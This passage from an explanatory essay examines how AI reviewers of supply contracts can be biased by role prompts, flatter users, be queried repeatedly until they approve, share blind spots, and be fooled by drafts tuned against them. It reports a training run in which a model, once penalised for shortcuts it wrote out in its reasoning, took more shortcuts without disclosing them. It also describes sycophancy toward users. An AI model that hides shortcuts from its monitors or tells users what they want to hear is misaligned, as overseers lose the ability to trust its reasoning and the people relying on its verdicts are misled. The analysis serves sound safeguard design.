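A role could affect the score by changing which passages the model looked up or how it interpreted them. To separate the two, Asaad and colleagues gave every role identical passages from each report. On average, 69% of the role's effect on the score remained. So even when an AI reviewer has the right documents, whoever writes its instructions can still influence its judgment.

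The growers' reviewer might use the same scale and approve any contract that scores above zero. On a neutral reading, one contract might score –0.10 and be rejected. If the operator's instructions describe the reviewer as an experienced dealmaker and this raises the score by 0.20, the contract passes. Asaad and colleagues did not test that role, so the 0.20 is a guess, but they found that roles could turn a recommendation to sell into one to buy.

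The researchers also kept the model as a neutral analyst and described the user's preferences instead. When the user had the short seller's outlook, the shift was 51% to 87% smaller, depending on the model. The remaining shift resembles flattery, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On average, about 19% of the user's measured influence ended up in the score that should have ignored the user. If a reviewer is told that the growers are desperate to sign, it might therefore rate the contract a little too highly, even if nobody has asked it to.

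This leftover influence was two to four times as large for smaller companies as for the biggest ones, perhaps because the models knew less about the smaller companies or because their filings were less standardised. A private fruit contract is even more obscure, so the influence could be larger there.

The scores still had some predictive value. Over the following year, shares of companies in the top fifth of neutral scores did about three percentage points better than those in the bottom fifth, averaged over all the roles and models. Some of that difference may come from memory, since the models' training data could have included these old filings and what happened afterward. Still, the result resembles what researchers found about bankers' valuations, which were both biased and informative. The strongest commercial models might also be steadier than the 12 in the study.

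### Asking until the answer is yes

An operator can shop for a favorable opinion more easily with an AI reviewer than a board can with banks. The operator can ask the AI the same question again in seconds, for almost nothing, and delete unwanted answers. A board has to pay for a second bank's opinion, and the bankers it turned away may tell others.

How much this helps depends on how often the answer changes. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash read company documents from 2025 for the 100 largest US stocks and recommended buying, holding or selling. When the researchers ran it again on the same text, the recommendation changed in about 11% of cases for managers' written discussions of results and 9% for transcripts of earnings calls. The National Law Review reports a harder test, in which models answered each legal question 1,000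 times. The best of them, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, gave the same conclusion and reasoning only 57% of the time on complex tasks. Newer models may well do better.

Suppose a refused contract had an 11% chance of approval each time the operator asked again. After ten more tries, the chance of at least one approval would be:

$$1 - 0.89^{10} \approx 69\%$$

This assumes that the AI reviewer is equally inconsistent on every contract, which is probably wrong. The same 11% would appear if 78% of contracts always got the same answer and the other 22% were like coin tosses, because two tosses differ half the time. Asking again would then never get a clearly bad contract approved, but asking up to ten times would get almost any borderline one approved, since ten tosses in a row come out as refusals only about once in a thousand times. The growers also need a reviewer most for borderline contracts.

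In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) judged the risk of "G-hacking" relatively low in finance and accounting tasks. G-hacking means running a model several times and reporting only the favourable results. But their simulations concerned statistical conclusions drawn from many outputs, where random errors tend to cancel out. The growers need one verdict on one contract, which a single favourable error can decide.

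An operator can also switch models. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five leading AI systems, in 158,388 trials, on the old legal question of whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity. Some theorists regard a contract as an option to perform or pay, so breaking it wrongs nobody. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberate breach wrongs the other side in a way that money can't fully repair.

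A model's leaning on this could matter to the growers. If the contract lets the buyer leave after three years for a $2 million fee, a reviewer that treats contracts as options would check whether the fee covers the growers' loss. A reviewer that takes promises more seriously might object to the clause whatever the fee. Neither would be wrong, just as bankers who define "fair" differently aren't wrong, but an operator who knew each model's leaning could pick the one that would give the verdict they wanted.

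### What an explanation is worth

Resnick's argument depends on people being able to audit an AI system's decisions. An AI reviewer can explain every clause at length, but its explanation can change along with its verdict. Asaad and colleagues compared one model's explanations of the same passages and found that it stressed different facts when writing as a short seller or another investor than when writing as a neutral analyst. A grower who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect it.

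Pressure to give good reasons can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A provider that trained a reviewer to give reasons customers like might get the same result by accident, and the reviewer's explanation might no longer reveal that it had only skimmed the quality standards on page 212.

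The economist Markus Brunnermeier is more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argues that AI agents may represent the world so differently from people that nobody can translate their decisions into human concepts. People trust doctors and auditors whose reasoning they can't follow because institutions back them, and he fears that AI agents will undermine this arrangement. His argument is theoretical and concerns agents in financial markets. It may be too pessimistic for contracts, because a person can read page 212 and check whether it lets the buyer cut the price.

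The growers also don't have to rely on explanations, because they can test what the AI reviewer does. The human panel could take only about four planted contracts a year. An AI reviewer could read 1,000 of them, each with a known fault, before the cooperative hired it. If it missed 200, the growers could estimate its true miss rate $m$ quite precisely:

$$m \approx 0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{1000}} \approx 17.5\%\ \text{to}\ 22.5\%$$

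Testing the panel on that scale would take 45,000 hours of reading, and nobody has ever measured a special committee or an investment bank this way. The ability to test AI reviewers like this is the best reason to take them seriously. The result would apply only to the version and instructions tested, so the cooperative would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the model. The test would also cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

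### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If one AI reviewer misses 20% of bad contracts, the natural remedy is to add another and require both to approve. How much this helps depends on how often the added reviewer misses the contracts that the original one missed:

$$\text{share that passes both} = \text{share the original misses} \times \text{share of those that the added one misses}$$

| Added reviewer | Share it misses of what the original missed | Bad contracts that pass both |
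|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| AI reviewer with unrelated mistakes | 20% | 4% |
| AI reviewer with similar mistakes | 60% | 12% |
| Human panel with unrelated mistakes | 30% | 6% |

When a second AI reviewer is added, the share of bad contracts that gets through falls by four-fifths if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but by only two-fifths if they make similar ones, even though the second reviewer is just as accurate on its own. The human panel misses more bad contracts than either AI reviewer, yet pairing it with an AI reviewer stops more of them than pairing two AI reviewers that make similar mistakes.

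AI reviewers from different providers will probably share some blind spots. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, warns that errors can be highly correlated even between different families of models, and that agreement often reflects a shared blind spot. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when AI models were asked how concerned they were about climate risk as investors, about 18% answered "extremely" and all the rest "very". They may be right, but if the food company offered a low price along with generous promises about sustainable farming, two AI reviewers from different providers might both give those promises too much weight.

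Human reviewers can pick up the same leaning. The study also found that financial analysts who used language models became more optimistic than other analysts about companies with good environmental and social records. Analysts chose whether to use AI, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a panellist prepares by asking a chatbot about the contract, their mistakes may no longer be unrelated to those of the AI reviewer.

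Although AI models share some views, they also differ a good deal. *Artificial Disagreement* (Mitts, Ofir and Shillo, 2026) examines AI models' readings of company disclosures, starting from the point that markets need disagreement, since few people would trade if everyone agreed on what a share was worth. Disagreement between models would help the growers in a different way if it marked the contracts that are hard to interpret, because the panel could then read only those.

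*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tested whether AI models disagree about a text because it is ambiguous. Models from seven providers scored companies' earnings calls on 13 measures. If ambiguity in the calls had caused the models to disagree, analysts and investors should have disagreed afterwards too. But the models' disagreement had no significant link to the spread or errors of analysts' forecasts, trading volume, the gap between buying and selling prices, or how much the share price moved. Much of the disagreement apparently came from the models themselves.

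Combining several models may help somewhat, because errors peculiar to one model tend to cancel out, though a bias they all share does not. But disagreement between models is a poor guide to where people should look, since two AI reviewers may disagree about a harmless clause and agree about the one that matters.

The other side can also deliberately cause shared mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies word their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. If the food company knew which model the growers used, it could go further and test successive drafts on its own copy until the clause on page 212 passed. This would be opinion shopping by the buyer, and the growers would never see the drafts that failed.

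### Who pays for a wrong approval

A person who approves a bad deal may lose money or their reputation. Human reviewers often avoid such losses, as the Southern Peru committee did, but RBC had to pay for misleading Rural/Metro's board. An AI reviewer has nothing to lose, so the growers would have to recover their loss from its provider.

The provider's contract may rule that out. Even if it doesn't, the law used against RBC would be hard to apply, because it requires knowing participation in someone else's breach of duty, and nobody at the provider would know that the model had overlooked page 212 of a fruit contract. A claim for carelessness would be easier to make, but the growers would have to show what a careful provider would have done differently, and a 20% miss rate might be the best anyone could offer.

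Resnick compares the situation to auditing before the collapse of Enron, the energy company. Investors relied on the judgments of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, but it was not directly accountable to them, and Congress then changed the rules. Li's proposal for duties of care and loyalty also aims at accountability, but those duties would not help the growers much unless someone had to pay for breaching them.

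Strict liability would give them someone to sue. It makes a company pay for the harm its product causes whether or not the company was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing interest in it as a way to make AI companies take safety seriously. Applied to AI reviewers, it would work like insurance. Suppose 20% of contracts are bad, the reviewer approves 20% of those, and each one costs the growers $6.6 million, the difference between the $72 million and $65.4 million contracts described earlier. The provider's average payout per contract would be:

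$$0.20 \times 0.20 \times \$6.6\text{ million} = \$264{,}000$$

That is 29 times what the human panel costs, though only about 0.4% of the contract's value, so growers might think it worth paying. But the provider would owe nothing for wrongly refusing a good contract, so it would have a strong incentive to make the reviewer refuse anything doubtful. Courts would also struggle to tell which approvals were wrong. A judge can find a harmful clause by reading the contract, but a price is too low only if the buyer would have paid more, and the buyer has no reason to admit that.

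Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. If the growers' AI provider had to pay for bad contracts, it might prefer to control the whole sale, including the negotiation. The same company would then negotiate and review the deal, which is the conflict the growers were trying to avoid.

### Setting up the growers' AI reviewer

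The changes that improved human reviewers can be adapted for AI, starting with appointment. The members, not the agent's operator, should choose the AI reviewer and write its instructions before the bargaining starts, when nobody has a deal to defend. The instructions need to define a bad contract, for instance one that pays less than another buyer offered or lets the buyer cut the price on its own. Following Asaad and colleagues, the members should ask for a neutral analyst's reading and a separate recommendation that considers what the growers want. Five hundred growers won't write instructions together, so they would have to trust a few people to do it, and those people could have ties of their own.

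The reviewer should come from a different provider than the negotiating agent, and preferably not from the one that supplies the buyer's agent. The provider then avoids the embarrassment of rejecting a deal its own product negotiated, and the reviewer shares fewer of the negotiating agent's mistakes. The provider should also have to disclose what it earns from the buyer, as a bank would. The members can't do much about leanings that all the models share.

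To prevent opinion shopping, the cooperative should allow one official query for each contract, with the wording fixed in advance, and someone outside the operator's control should keep the log. The query could consist of one run or a set number of runs. If the members set the number at five and took the majority answer, a reviewer that gave a wrong answer 11% of the time at random would get the majority wrong only about 1% of the time. Five runs would not help with a mistake the model makes every time, or with a contract on which it is equally likely to give either answer.

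A log can't stop the buyer or the operator from testing drafts on a private copy of the reviewing model. To counter this, the cooperative could keep a list of approved reviewers and pick one at random after both sides have settled the final text. With five on the list, a contract tuned to fool one of them would have a one-in-five chance of being reviewed by that model, although wording that fools one model may fool others.

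The AI reviewer should read the whole contract and the complete log of the negotiation, not the agent's summary. For each of the 400 contracts, it could then check whether the price on page 12 still holds under the quality standard on page 212, or whether the agent ignored a better offer. By comparing the contracts, it could also notice that one buyer always pays less than the others. A reviewer that saw both sets of forecasts would have helped Dole's committee, but Dole's managers had given the committee only one. An AI reviewer is no better than a person at finding documents it hasn't been given, and the buyer can still word the contract to mislead it.

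The human panel would keep a smaller job, checking a sample of the contracts the AI reviewer approves. Suppose 80 of 400 contracts are bad, and the AI reviewer approves 16 of them along with 304 good ones. If the panel only has time to read a random 40 of those 320 approved contracts, on average it will see two bad ones and catch one or two of them, and more than 14 will still go through.

Random checks therefore stop few bad contracts directly. In Gujarat they worked largely because the auditors knew about them and had something to lose. With an AI reviewer, it is the software's provider who will worry about being caught, if part of the fee depends on what the panel finds. The panel might spend half its time on random contracts and half on the largest ones, where a mistake costs most. The panellists should read without AI help, or they will begin to make the same mistakes as the AI reviewer.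 They must also finish before the contract takes effect.

Repeated mistakes are a greater danger with an AI reviewer than with a panel. A tired panellist who skips a page usually harms the growers once. If a model makes an error on a type of clause, it will probably make the same error in every contract, and buyers who discover this can put the clause in all of them. By the time the panel draws one of these contracts, dozens of others may bind the cooperative for seven years. The cooperative can rerun a corrected reviewer over its old contracts in an afternoon and find every copy of the clause, but it can remove the clause only if the buyers agree or the contracts already give it the right to renegotiate.
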